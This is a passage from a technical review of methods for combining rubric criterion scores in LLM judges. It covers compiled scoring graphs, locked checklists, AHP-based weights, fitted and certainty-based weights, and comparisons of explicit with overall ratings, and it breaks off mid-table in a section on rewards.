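1. **Compile.** The model receives the task, the rubric and any reference material, but none of the answers. It writes a graph whose nodes are either criteria to score or operations on scores.
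2. **Validate.** Ordinary code checks that the graph has no loops, that every node leads to the single final result and that each operation receives the right kind of input. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and a limited number of attempts to repair the graph.
3. **Execute.** The judge scores each criterion without seeing the other criteria's scores. Code then runs each operation as soon as its inputs are ready. A *transform* converts a score to another form, a *reduce* combines several scores into one, and a *gate* applies a cap or veto.
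4. **Read out.** Code converts the final score to the reporting scale, or compares two answers' scores and applies the rule for ties.

In the running example, a reduce operation would calculate A's weighted average of 2.9. A transform would turn A's correctness score of 2 into a failure flag, and the gate would use that flag to lower 2.9 to 2. For B, the gate would output 3.8, which the readout would round to 4. The system records every intermediate value, so a developer can see which step changed a rating.

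Chen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of answers with reference scores from 1 to 5, using GPT-OSS-120B for both compiling and judging. They compared it with a prompt modeled on Prometheus and with a weighted rule applied to the same criterion scores that the graph used. The table gives the share of answers that got exactly the reference score, with the Spearman rank correlation in brackets.

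| Dataset | Prometheus-style | Weighted rule | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 43.30% (0.623) | 44.26% (0.649) | 50.05% (0.659) |
| HelpSteer2 | 38.97% (0.444) | 40.49% (0.446) | 43.75% (0.427) |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.70% (0.424) | 32.96% (0.382) | 33.32% (0.386) |
| BiGGen | 43.52% (0.588) | 41.91% (0.590) | 44.51% (0.591) |

Exact agreement was 0.62 to 6.75 percentage points higher than with Prometheus-style scoring, and 0.36 to 5.79 points higher than with the weighted rule. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, whose reference scores come from an AI model.

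The graph was no better at ranking answers correctly. Its rank correlation was lower than that of Prometheus-style scoring on HelpSteer2 and SummEval, and almost the same on BiGGen. On UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA, it beat Prometheus-style scoring but not a method modeled on FLASK, which scores skills separately and had a rank correlation of 0.669.

These results suggest that much of the gain comes from where the system sets the cutoffs between whole-number scores. The graph gave a 5 to some answers that the strongest baseline scored 4. This was right for answers with a reference score of 5 and wrong for some with a reference score of 4. On HelpSteer2, the weighted rule also placed more answers within one point of the reference (82.4 against 80.8 percent). The graph and the weighted rule differ in both operations and readout, so comparing them can't show how much the gates and other operations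 contributed.

The benefit also depends on the judge. On HelpSteer2, the graph beat Prometheus-style scoring by 4.78 points with one judge and by 0.25 points with Qwen3.5-35B, but trailed it by 1.04 points with GLM-4.7.

Chen and colleagues repeated the whole process six times, with new graphs and new judgments each time. Exact agreement had a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.84 points across the runs. Individual scores can change often even when this variation is small. For example, if a quarter of HelpSteer2's 1,038 answers independently switched at random between matching and missing the reference score, exact agreement would have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same answer got the same score across runs.

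### A valid graph can be wrong

The validator checks that a graph will run, but it doesn't check that the graph matches the rubric. If the rubric caps the rating when correctness is "2 or lower" and the model writes "lower than 2", the graph is still valid, but answer A keeps its uncapped rating of 2.9. Replaying the calculation will reproduce the error every time.

In the experiments, the system accepted the first graph that passed the validator, and nobody checked whether it captured the rubric's meaning. Chen and colleagues instead rely on agreement with the reference scores to judge whether the graphs capture the rubrics. This is a weak test of any one graph because average agreement over thousands of answers can be high even if some graphs are wrong.

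A developer can test the graph before the judge sees any answers, because it already exists by then. In the example, scores of 2, 3, 5 and 5 should give 2, and scores of 3, 3, 5 and 5 should give 3.4. A few such cases on either side of each cutoff would catch the mistake above, swapped weights and misplaced gates. A person has to work out the expected ratings from the rubric by hand, since a model that misread the rubric once may misread it again when writing the tests.

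If the rubric doesn't specify a trade-off, no correct translation exists. A compiler that adds its own weights makes the same kind of unsupported choice that Pan and colleagues found in judges. The choice is at least visible, and the model makes it without information about which answer would benefit. But the experiments compiled a new graph for every task, so two queries with the same rubric could still get different weights.

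### RULERS

Compiling once and reusing the result avoids that problem. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RULERS, that does this for a whole set of answers. A model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, grouped under broader traits such as organization, and writes rules for what evidence each item needs. The system then locks the checklist and stores a hash, a short code computed from the checklist's text that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the text.

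The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear) and quotes the answer as evidence. Code checks that each quote appears in the sentence or paragraph the judge cited. This catches invented quotes, but not genuine quotes that fail to support the mark. Code then adds up the marks for each trait and converts the total to the trait's scale. For example, five items marked 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 earn 6 of 10 possible points, which becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

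The last step, calibration, adjusts for judges that are harsher or more lenient than people. Hong and colleagues fit a formula to 200 answers with human scores, then stretch or compress its results to match the distribution of those scores. The formula stays fixed for all later answers, so the calculation can be repeated, but it doesn't come from the rubric. In their worked example, a student essay gets 4, 4, 3 and 3 on its traits and a final score of 4, and the formula's inputs include the essay's length and the judge's stated confidence. Such a formula can predict human scores well while rewarding something that isn't in the rubric.

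The table compares RULERS with CheckEval, another method that combines checklist answers, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Dataset | CheckEval | CheckEval with calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| English learners' essays (DREsS) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
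| Text written from data (WebNLG) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone explains most of the improvement on summaries but much less of it on the two sets of essays. Across four judges and four datasets, RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 cases, though the methods it was compared with had no calibration. All four judges were models from 2024.

Removing the lock, so that the judge interpreted the original rubric afresh, lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets. Each drop was small relative to its statistical uncertainty.

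Hong and colleagues found that agreement with human scores mostly held up when they reworded the rubric or reversed its order. But they didn't score the same answers repeatedly with the same locked checklist, so the results don't show how repeatable the judgments are.

Compiling each rubric three times gave varying results. For summaries, an average of 11.7 of the 20 items called for a quotation from a single sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2. One of the three checklists for school essays also contained an item with no basis in the official rubric. Locking a checklist ensures that every answer is judged with the same items, but a faulty checklist will then affect every answer. A person should therefore compare the checklist with the rubric before locking it.

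## Where should the weights come from?

Code that combines criterion scores applies whatever weights it receives. A developer can get those weights from four main sources, and a large weight means something different in each case.

| Source of the weights | What a large weight means | What the source assumes |
|---|---|---|
| People state them | People care a lot about the criterion | People can turn their priorities into numbers |
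| A model compares criteria in pairs | The model rates the criterion as more important than the others | The model's priorities match those of the people who use the ratings |
| A formula fitted to human ratings | The criterion helps to predict the ratings | The raters valued the right things, and new answers resemble the old ones |
| The reliability of the judging | The judge's verdict on the criterion is steady | Little of importance is lost when unsteady verdicts count less |

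A criterion's importance is separate from how reliably a judge can score it. The safety of medical advice, for example, matters a great deal but can be hard to judge. Some criteria that are easy to judge, such as whether an answer stays under 200 words, may hardly matter.

### From stated weights to paired comparisons

The simplest option is for people to set the weights by hand, as Rao and Callison-Burch's framework allows. The people who will rely on the ratings seem the right ones to do this, because the weights help define a good answer. But few people could explain why correctness should count for 0.5 and not 0.6. Expert weights are also costly when every prompt has its own rubric, as Yang and colleagues point out. Even when people set the weights, a criterion's effective weight still depends on how widely its scores vary.

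People usually find it easier to compare two criteria at a time. Thomas Saaty built the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) on such comparisons in the 1970s. For each pair of criteria, someone says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose a developer gives correctness a 3 against completeness and a 5 against tone, and gives completeness a 2 against tone. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals:

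| | Correctness | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Completeness** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Tone** | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

AHP looks for weights whose ratios match this table as well as possible. If the match were perfect, the entry in row *i* and column *j* would be wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying each entry in row *i* by its column's weight would then give wᵢ every time, and with *n* criteria the row would add up to *n* × wᵢ. Real comparisons rarely match perfectly, so AHP uses the weights that satisfy

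A**w** = λ**w**

where A is the table, **w** is the list of weights and λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. Mathematicians call this **w** the principal eigenvector.

With three criteria, a shortcut gives exactly the same answer. Taking the cube root of the product of each row's entries gives 2.466, 0.874 and 0.464. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.65 for correctness, 0.23 for completeness and 0.12 for tone.

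### What the consistency ratio measures

The developer's three comparisons don't quite agree. If correctness is 3 times as important as completeness, and completeness is twice as important as tone, correctness should be 6 times as important as tone, but the developer said 5. AHP measures such disagreements with the consistency ratio. For comparisons that agree perfectly, λ equals the number of criteria, and any disagreement makes it larger. Here λ is about 3.0037. The consistency index is

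(λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.0037 / 2 ≈ 0.0018

The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index of randomly filled tables, about 0.58 for three criteria. The ratio here is about 0.003, far below the conventional limit of 0.10. If the developer had rated tone 5 times as important as correctness, the three comparisons would form a cycle and the ratio would be about 1.2, meaning the table would be less consistent than the average random one.

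The weights can be wrong even when the ratio is low. Suppose a model gets every comparison backwards and rates completeness 3 times as important as correctness, tone 5 times as important as correctness, and tone twice as important as completeness. The ratio is still 0.003, but the weights are now 0.11 for correctness, 0.31 for completeness and 0.58 for tone. In the running example without clarity, answer A scores 2, 3 and 5 on these criteria, and answer B scores 4, 4 and 3. B wins by 3.9 to 2.6 with the original weights, but A wins by 4.1 to 3.4 with the reversed ones. A model that rates every pair equally important would get an even better ratio, exactly 0.

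### Fuzzy comparisons and DualJudge

In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had language models make the comparisons. They tested the resulting judges on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers to hard questions in mathematics, reasoning, coding and academic subjects. When the consistency ratio exceeded 0.15, code adjusted the entries that clashed most with the others. If that failed, the model made new comparisons.

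They also tested a fuzzy version of AHP, which replaces each comparison with a low, a middle and a high value. The model outputs a confidence score for each comparison, and higher confidence narrows the range. For example, if a 3 starts with a range of 2–4, a confidence of 0.8 narrows it to 2.8–3.2. The method then calculates a low, middle and high weight for each criterion and averages the three.

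This may not change the weights much. In the three-criterion example, if each comparison could be off by one point in either direction and the model's confidence was zero, the weights would be 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13. Ordinary AHP gives 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12.

Their combined method, DualJudge, mixes the AHP-based score with a direct overall score from the same model:

final score = *a* × AHP score + (1 − *a*) × direct score, where *a* = e^(−7 × consistency ratio)

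The AHP score gets 98 percent of the weight when the consistency ratio is 0.003 and about 50 percent when it is 0.10. The formula uses consistency as a measure of reliability, so the reversed comparisons above would also get 98 percent.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the small judge gpt-oss-20b agreed with the reference answer on 69.83 percent of pairs when it scored directly and on 77.60 percent with the fuzzy version of DualJudge. The larger gpt-oss-120b improved from 75.81 to 82.10 percent with the ordinary version of DualJudge. But the best judge, qwen3.5-35b, did not improve on this scale, reaching 87.38 percent with direct scoring and between 85.47 and 87.19 percent with the structured methods. He et al. suggest that strong models may already handle trade-offs between criteria internally.

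Something other than the weights may have helped the weaker judges. The structured methods also made them consider separate criteria, and the study didn't test equal weights on the same criterion scores. Some of the gain could come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores often tie. In one of the paper's examples, direct scoring gives a tie and both versions of AHP choose an answer. JudgeBench's labels also depend on which answer is correct, so they can't show whether a judge gives tone the right weight against correctness.

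Nor do the results show whether AHP makes ratings more repeatable, because He and colleagues cached all model outputs to remove sampling variation.

### Asking only which criterion matters more

A model that can tell that correctness matters more than tone may have no good basis for choosing a ratio of 5 rather than 4. Yang and colleagues therefore propose importance-aware weighting, in which the model only chooses which of two criteria is more important for a given prompt, or answers "neither". The method uses the same fixed ratio whenever the model picks one criterion over another, then calculates the weights as in AHP.

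The method also checks whether the order of the criteria affects the answer. The model compares each pair twice, once with each criterion listed first, and the method counts a win only if both answers agree. If the model picks whichever criterion is listed first, the method treats the two as equally important.

When the consistency ratio is too high, the model compares all pairs again with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent. A sensible ranking can trigger this step. Suppose the model ranks correctness above completeness and completeness above tone, and every win counts as 3. The weights are 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and the consistency ratio is 0.12, because full consistency would require correctness to beat tone by 9 (3 × 3), but the method allows only 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the weights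 still keep the ranking's order.

They compared the method with equal weights on six benchmarks of paired answers, using the same criterion verdicts for both. GPT-4.1 set the weights and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the criteria. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with half credit for ties.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | Importance-aware weights |
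|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (Chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (Chat-Hard) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (Precise-IF) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

This comparison changes only the weights, so it is better evidence about them than the DualJudge results. The gains over equal weights were modest, at 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The lead over the best of seven rival weighting methods was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and part of that lead may be because Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark.

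When the model compared all the pairs in a single request instead of separately, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3 to 75.8 percent, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Revising inconsistent comparisons raised accuracy on five of the six benchmarks and made no difference on JudgeBench, though consistency doesn't guarantee good weights. The study didn't isolate the effect of the order check or test whether a second run would produce the same weights.

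One of the rival methods gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to move together. It beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points in these tests. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) applied the same weighting to another fixed set of criterion verdicts and found a gain of at most 0.27 points. With one of its judges, no weighted method beat the plain average. Gains this small may therefore not carry over to a different rubric or judge.

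Importance-aware weighting sets the weights before the model sees any answers, so the model can't choose weights that favor a particular answer. All answers to a prompt share the same weights, but each prompt gets its own, so equal ratings on two prompts may not mean the same thing. Each round takes *K*(*K* − 1) requests for *K* criteria, or 90 requests for ten criteria.

### Fitting the weights to human ratings

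A developer can collect human ratings and find the formula that best predicts them, instead of asking what matters. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early application of this method to LLM judges. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo nine questions about a conversation with an IT help assistant. Eight were about specific qualities, such as conciseness and the choice of citations, and one was about the user's overall satisfaction. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

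A small neural network then turned these probabilities into a prediction of how a particular person would rate the conversation from 1 to 4. Each of its two hidden layers multiplies its inputs by W + Wᵃ, where W is the same for everyone and Wᵃ is an adjustment for person *a*. This adjustment lets the network learn that one person cares more about citations and another rarely gives a 4. The training data were 741 sets of ratings by 24 people, covering 250 conversations with simulated users.

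The table gives the results on 223 conversations with real users. The error is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the person's rating that counts large misses more heavily.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Overall rating only, adjusted for each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, same formula for everyone | 0.60 | 0.20 |
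| All nine questions, adjusted for each person | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| As above, plus the person's own answers on the eight qualities | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The errors and correlations are hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, the full method had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. Always guessing the average rating gave an error of 0.82, and with that much spread in the ratings, a correlation of 0.40 should mean an error of at least 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlations differently, perhaps within each person's ratings. In that case, much of the drop in error could come from learning how generously each person rates.

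The last row of the table suggests that the criterion scores were a bigger problem than the formula. When the network also received people's own answers on the eight qualities, the correlation doubled. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old judge, so the gap is probably smaller with newer judges.

Fitting also measures how useful each question is for prediction, which can differ from how important it is. Leaving out the question about whether citations were present reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.08, the largest drop for any question. This may be because GPT-3.5 answered that question more accurately than the others, rather than because users cared most about citations. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that a fitted formula can fail once people start writing texts to score well on it.

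Later methods apply the idea at different steps. RULERS, Hong and colleagues' locked-checklist system, fits only the final conversion to human scores. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on labeled answers to choose a weight for each criterion. Rankings based on these learned weights were more accurate than those based on equal weights in nine of ten settings, by 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points, and less accurate by 0.19 points in the tenth. Fan and colleagues caution that such weights need labeled data and tend to overfit.

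Even a simple adjustment needs a fair number of human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) stretched and shifted a judge's scores on each rubric to match human scores, and found no clear improvement with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. A formula with a separate weight for every criterion has more numbers to estimate, so it will probably need more human-rated items.

### Weighting criteria by how well they separate texts

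*Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) also uses human data, but doesn't fit a prediction formula. Its system, UniScore, starts with an outside signal of quality, such as the number of "helpful" votes on a product review. A small model then scores the reviews with the most votes and those with the fewest on each criterion.

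For each criterion, UniScore measures how different the two groups' scores are, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance is 0 if the scores have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Code then converts the difference between two criteria's distances into an AHP comparison:

comparison = 1 + 8 × (larger distance − smaller distance)

If specificity has a distance of 0.60 and expertise has a distance of 0.35, specificity is rated 1 + 8 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 3 relative to expertise. A criterion gets a negative weight if the low-vote group scored higher on it.

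On 2,561 Amazon software reviews, UniScore's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with helpful votes, compared with 0.38 for linear regression and 0.41 for a neural network. A single overall rating from the same small model had a correlation of −0.11. UniScore did about as well as the neural network on news summaries. On tweets labeled for signs of depression, it had the best F1 score (0.735), which counts both missed cases and false alarms, but slightly lower accuracy than regression.

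How well a criterion separates reviews can differ greatly from how important it is. On the Amazon reviews, length got a weight of 0.47, specificity 0.18, expertise 0.17, clarity of sentiment −0.11 and consistency −0.07. UniScore therefore lowers a review's rating slightly for being free of contradictions. Bang and colleagues note that this weight is small and that regression relied even more on length (0.79). These weights may be fine for predicting votes, but few people would choose them for a rubric.

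The consistency ratios never exceeded 0.04 in 300 random samples, but this isn't strong support for the weights. The comparisons all come from one list of distances, so they could hardly contradict each other.

The method also risks giving too little weight to rare failures. If nearly every text in both groups is safe, safety has a distance close to 0. If the only other criterion has a distance of 0.5, safety would get a weight of only 0.17, because the sample contains too few unsafe texts to separate the groups.

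### Weighting criteria by the judge's certainty

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is reworded. (This is not the paper that introduced TradeoffBench.) The judge checks each pass/fail criterion at temperature 0 with six prompts that mean the same thing, and takes the majority verdict. If five of the six prompts give a pass, the verdict is a pass and the pass share is 5/6.

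The method then compares this result with about 2,000 earlier verdicts whose correct labels are known. For each earlier verdict, it calculates the gap between the pass share and the correct label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The weight of a new verdict is

(1 + number of earlier gaps at least as large as the new one) / (1 + number of earlier verdicts)

where the new gap is the distance between the pass share and the majority verdict. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Suppose there are 1,999 earlier verdicts and 399 of them have a gap of at least 1/6. A new verdict with one dissenting prompt then gets a weight of 400/2,000 = 0.2. A unanimous verdict has a gap of 0, so it always gets a weight of 1. Code then divides each weight by the total for that answer.

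The method was more accurate than equal weights in all 15 combinations of three judges and five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the RewardBench 2 subset, where accuracy rose from 62.5 to 75.9 percent. A majority vote over the six prompts with equal weights reached 68.2 percent there, so the vote alone explains part of the gain. The same judge improved from 63.3 to 69.8 percent on ResearchQA, but that benchmark has only 169 pairs, so the improvement amounts to 11 pairs. The study didn't test a plain average of the pass shares, which is simpler and would also reduce the effect of uncertain verdicts.

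Rubric quality affected accuracy far more than the weights did. On RubricBench, with equal weights, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 50.1 percent when generated rubrics replaced human-checked ones. Conformal weighting raised accuracy with the generated rubrics only to 51.5 percent.

The weights depend on the answer as well as the question, which makes ratings harder to compare because two answers with the same verdicts can get very different ratings. Suppose two answers both pass on correctness and fail on tone. If the verdicts on the first answer are unanimous, each gets a weight of 1, and the answer is rated 1/2 = 0.50. If one prompt disagrees about the second answer's tone, that failure gets a weight of 0.2, and the answer is rated 1/1.2 = 0.83.

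### When the hard criterion is the important one

Weighting by certainty is dangerous when the judge is unsure about an important criterion. Suppose a medical rubric covers safety, completeness and clarity. Answer D is complete and clear but recommends a dangerous dose. The judge correctly fails it on safety under five of the six prompts, so that failure gets a weight of 0.2. Answer E is safe and complete but unclear. All the other verdicts are unanimous.

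| Weighting | Answer D (unsafe) | Answer E (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Certainty only | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Importance only (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Importance × certainty | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Weighting by certainty turns a tie into a clear win for D, the dangerous answer, even though every majority verdict is correct. Multiplying importance by certainty keeps E ahead but shrinks its lead from 0.40 to 0.03. If the importance weights were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, D would win even after the multiplication.

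The guarantee that Pan, Yang and colleagues prove doesn't rule this out. If the new cases resemble the earlier ones, at most 10 percent of verdicts will be both correct and given a weight of 0.1 or less before the final division. But this limit is an average over all criteria, so the affected verdicts could be concentrated on safety. The researchers also state that a wrong verdict won't necessarily get a low weight. If the judge misses the dangerous dose under all six prompts, the mistaken pass gets the full weight of 1. None of the benchmark subsets in the study focuses on safety.

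Their own example shows that reducing a criterion's weight can limit the effect of a judge's error but can't correct it. An anxious user asks for advice about an interview. People prefer a warm answer to a curt one, but the judge wrongly gives the curt answer credit for empathy, so it wins by four criteria to three. Ignoring the empathy criterion would leave the answers tied at three each. The warm answer wins only if empathy counts and the judge scores it correctly.

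A model that compares the importance of criteria would probably rank safety high, but Yang and colleagues warn that it may lack the knowledge to make these comparisons in fields such as healthcare. They suggest adding comparisons that experts specify. People could also state how serious each kind of violation would be. Chen, Sun and colleagues, who developed *CalibratedRubric*, leave scoring based on seriousness to future work.

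It is safer to keep the importance weights fixed and use uncertainty to pick out unsteady verdicts on important criteria for rechecking. With the importance weights in the table, D gets 0.40 if it fails on safety and 1.00 if it passes, while E stays at 0.80. The winner depends only on the safety verdict, so a person should check that one.

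## Is explicit aggregation better than one overall judgment?

Explicit aggregation makes a rating easier to check, but it doesn't reliably bring ratings closer to those people give, and a plain weighted sum can be a poor reward for training. The effect of explicit aggregation on rating stability is largely untested.

Many comparisons change more than the combining step, because explicit aggregation usually comes with a rubric and a separate judge call for each criterion. A rubric can help even when the judge combines the criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues trained medical models on overall ratings from four judges, with and without a rubric. With the smallest judge, the rubric raised the trained model's score on HealthBench from 22.0 to 26.7 percent. With a judge twice that size, the score rose only from 24.9 to 25.0 percent. If a rubric with a computed sum beats a rating without a rubric,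 the improvement may therefore come from the rubric rather than the sum.

### Stability

Given the same criterion scores, code always returns the same overall rating, but an LLM judge may not. The size of this advantage is unknown because the main studies comparing the two methods didn't repeatedly rate the same answers with both.

A total computed in code also includes any noise in the criterion scores. Suppose a rubric has ten pass/fail criteria and each verdict flips independently in 10 percent of runs. On a scale from 0 to 10, the computed total has a standard deviation of about 0.95. A judge that gives an overall 7 in 80 percent of runs and an 8 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.4. The overall rating could therefore be steadier, even though nobody can reconstruct how the judge reached it.

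### Four rules, one set of verdicts

*From Structure to Validity* isolates the combining step better than most studies because it applied four aggregation rules to identical criterion verdicts. It measured how often the preferred answer scored higher across 1,500 test cases. The flat rule weights each criterion by a model-assigned importance score from 1 to 5, while the tree rule groups related criteria and combines scores group by group. The study tested each rule with and without the adjustment for criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

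| Aggregation rule | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat, adjusted | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, adjusted | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The best and worst rules differ by 1.0 point with one judge and 1.9 with the other. The only improvement over the flat rule is four cases out of 1,500. Wainer and Dawes would have predicted such small differences for weights that all have the correct sign, and the results give reason to doubt that clever weighting alone will produce large gains.

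However, all four rules are explicit, so the test can't show whether a judge would have combined the same verdicts better or worse. It also includes no repeated runs or gates. Two rules with the same accuracy can get different cases wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on a single rating.

The choice of criteria made more difference than the rule for combining their scores. On six benchmarks, the study compared a judge that had no rubric with several rubric methods. Rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone did worse than the judge with no rubric on three benchmarks, including JudgeBench (58.6 against 63.1 percent), and better on the other three. The study's own rubrics, which were refined by testing draft criteria on sample answers, did better than the judge with no rubric on all six, by 1.2 to 10.1 points.

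### Essays and instructions

Huynh and colleagues compared overall ratings with criterion scores on two datasets where people had given both. The first contained student essays from three writing tasks. The second was InfoBench, where three experts assessed how well language models had followed 50 instructions. The experts rated each output from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about the parts of the instruction.

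GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both old models, rated the same material. The table gives Kendall's tau between model and human ratings, separately for overall ratings and criterion scores. The ranges for the essays cover four or five criteria.

| Task | Judge | Overall rating | Criteria in separate calls | Criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay task 1 | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.388–0.464 |
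| Essay task 1 | Llama | 0.576 | 0.491–0.559 | 0.477–0.559 |
| Essay task 4 | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.595–0.696 |
| Essay task 4 | Llama | 0.700 | 0.630–0.698 | 0.573–0.693 |
| Essay task 6 | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.510–0.652 |
| Essay task 6 | Llama | 0.666 | 0.542–0.680 | 0.496–0.648 |
| Instructions | GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Instructions | Llama | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

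Splitting the judgment helped GPT-4o on essay task 1, where its separate scores for four of the five criteria agreed with human ratings better than its overall rating did. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this task's overall rubric is unusually complex, so splitting it makes judging easier. But Llama used the same rubric, and its overall rating agreed with human ratings better than any of its criterion scores did. On the other essay tasks, the overall rating usually did better for both judges.

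The instruction data make a cleaner comparison because both formats cover the same requirements, and the overall rating did better with both judges. Huynh and colleagues point out that the share of "yes" answers treats every part of an instruction as equally important. Equal weighting could explain a mismatch with people's overall ratings, but it doesn't explain this result, because the comparison here is with people's own yes/no answers. The drop when the judge answered all the questions in one call has a clearer cause. The judges leaned heavily towards "yes", which lost distinctions that no aggregation rule can recover.

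Better instructions can narrow the gap. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o score the criteria separately and gave it three example essays and more context. Its agreement on all five criteria of essay task 1 rose to between 0.472 and 0.554, above the agreement for its overall rating.

They also checked whether each judge's overall ratings fit its criterion scores. For the essays, they compared the criterion scores by Pareto dominance. With separate calls and the original rubrics, tau was 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.69 to 0.85 for Llama, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for people. The models look more coherent, but the two sets of human scores came from different people using rubrics that didn't quite match. One rubric excluded spelling and grammar conventions, while the other included them. A halo effect would also make a model look coherent. And Pareto dominance can't rank a pair of essays when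 the criteria conflict, so this test provides little information about the pairs where the choice of aggregation rule matters most.

### Relevance judgments in search

A study of search engines comes closer to a direct test, because it gave the same criterion scores to a judge and to a formula. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had models grade passages from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how exactly the passage answers the query, how much of it is about the query, whether it is on topic and whether it gives useful context. In the implicit version, a second prompt showed the model the query, the passage and the four grades and asked for an overall relevance label from 0 to 3. In the explicit version, code added the grades and converted the total:

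| Sum of the four grades | 0–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One query was about whether larger lobsters become tougher when cooked. A passage about overcooking lobster tails got grades of 1, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 7 and give a label of 2. A passage comparing the meat from different parts of a lobster got 1, 1, 2 and 1, which gives a label of 1. The second prompt produced the same labels, and the human assessors also chose them.

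Farzi and Dietz then ranked search systems by these labels and compared the rankings with those based on human labels. They made 36 comparisons, using three models, three datasets and several measures of search quality. The prompt's rankings agreed better with the human-based ones in 16 comparisons, the sum's agreed better in 17, and the two tied in three. The sum had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its cutoffs on human judgments.

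Despite the near tie, some differences were large. With Llama 3 8B on the 2019 dataset, the rankings by mean average precision had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.35 when a prompt combined the criterion grades and 0.67 when the grades were summed. A single direct prompt that asked only for a yes or no reached 0.75. On the 2020 dataset, another direct prompt reached 0.92, compared with 0.62 and 0.88 for the two criteria-based methods. Grading the criteria and combining them by prompt also took more than five times as long as one direct prompt with the same 8B model.

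A good ranking of systems doesn't require good individual labels. On the main dataset, the prompt-based rankings correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking by the primary measure, yet only 39 percent of the labels matched the human ones. Of 1,994 passages that people marked irrelevant, the model gave 1,223 a label of 1 or higher. This leniency did little harm to the rankings because it affected all the systems, but a developer who used the labels to filter passages would keep many irrelevant ones.

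Results for other methods described earlier are also mixed. Graph-Structured Rubrics improved exact agreement with reference scores more than it improved rankings, and DualJudge helped weaker judges but not the strongest one.

### When the rating becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A small flaw in the scoring matters more here than in a benchmark, because training pushes the model to exploit it.

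Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Explicit aggregation weighted the pass/fail verdicts at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding known pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge gave one rating from 1 to 10. The table gives the trained models' scores from the first version of the paper. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test.

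| Benchmark | Rubrics written by | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (1,000 cases) | GPT-4o | 29.8% | 31.9% |
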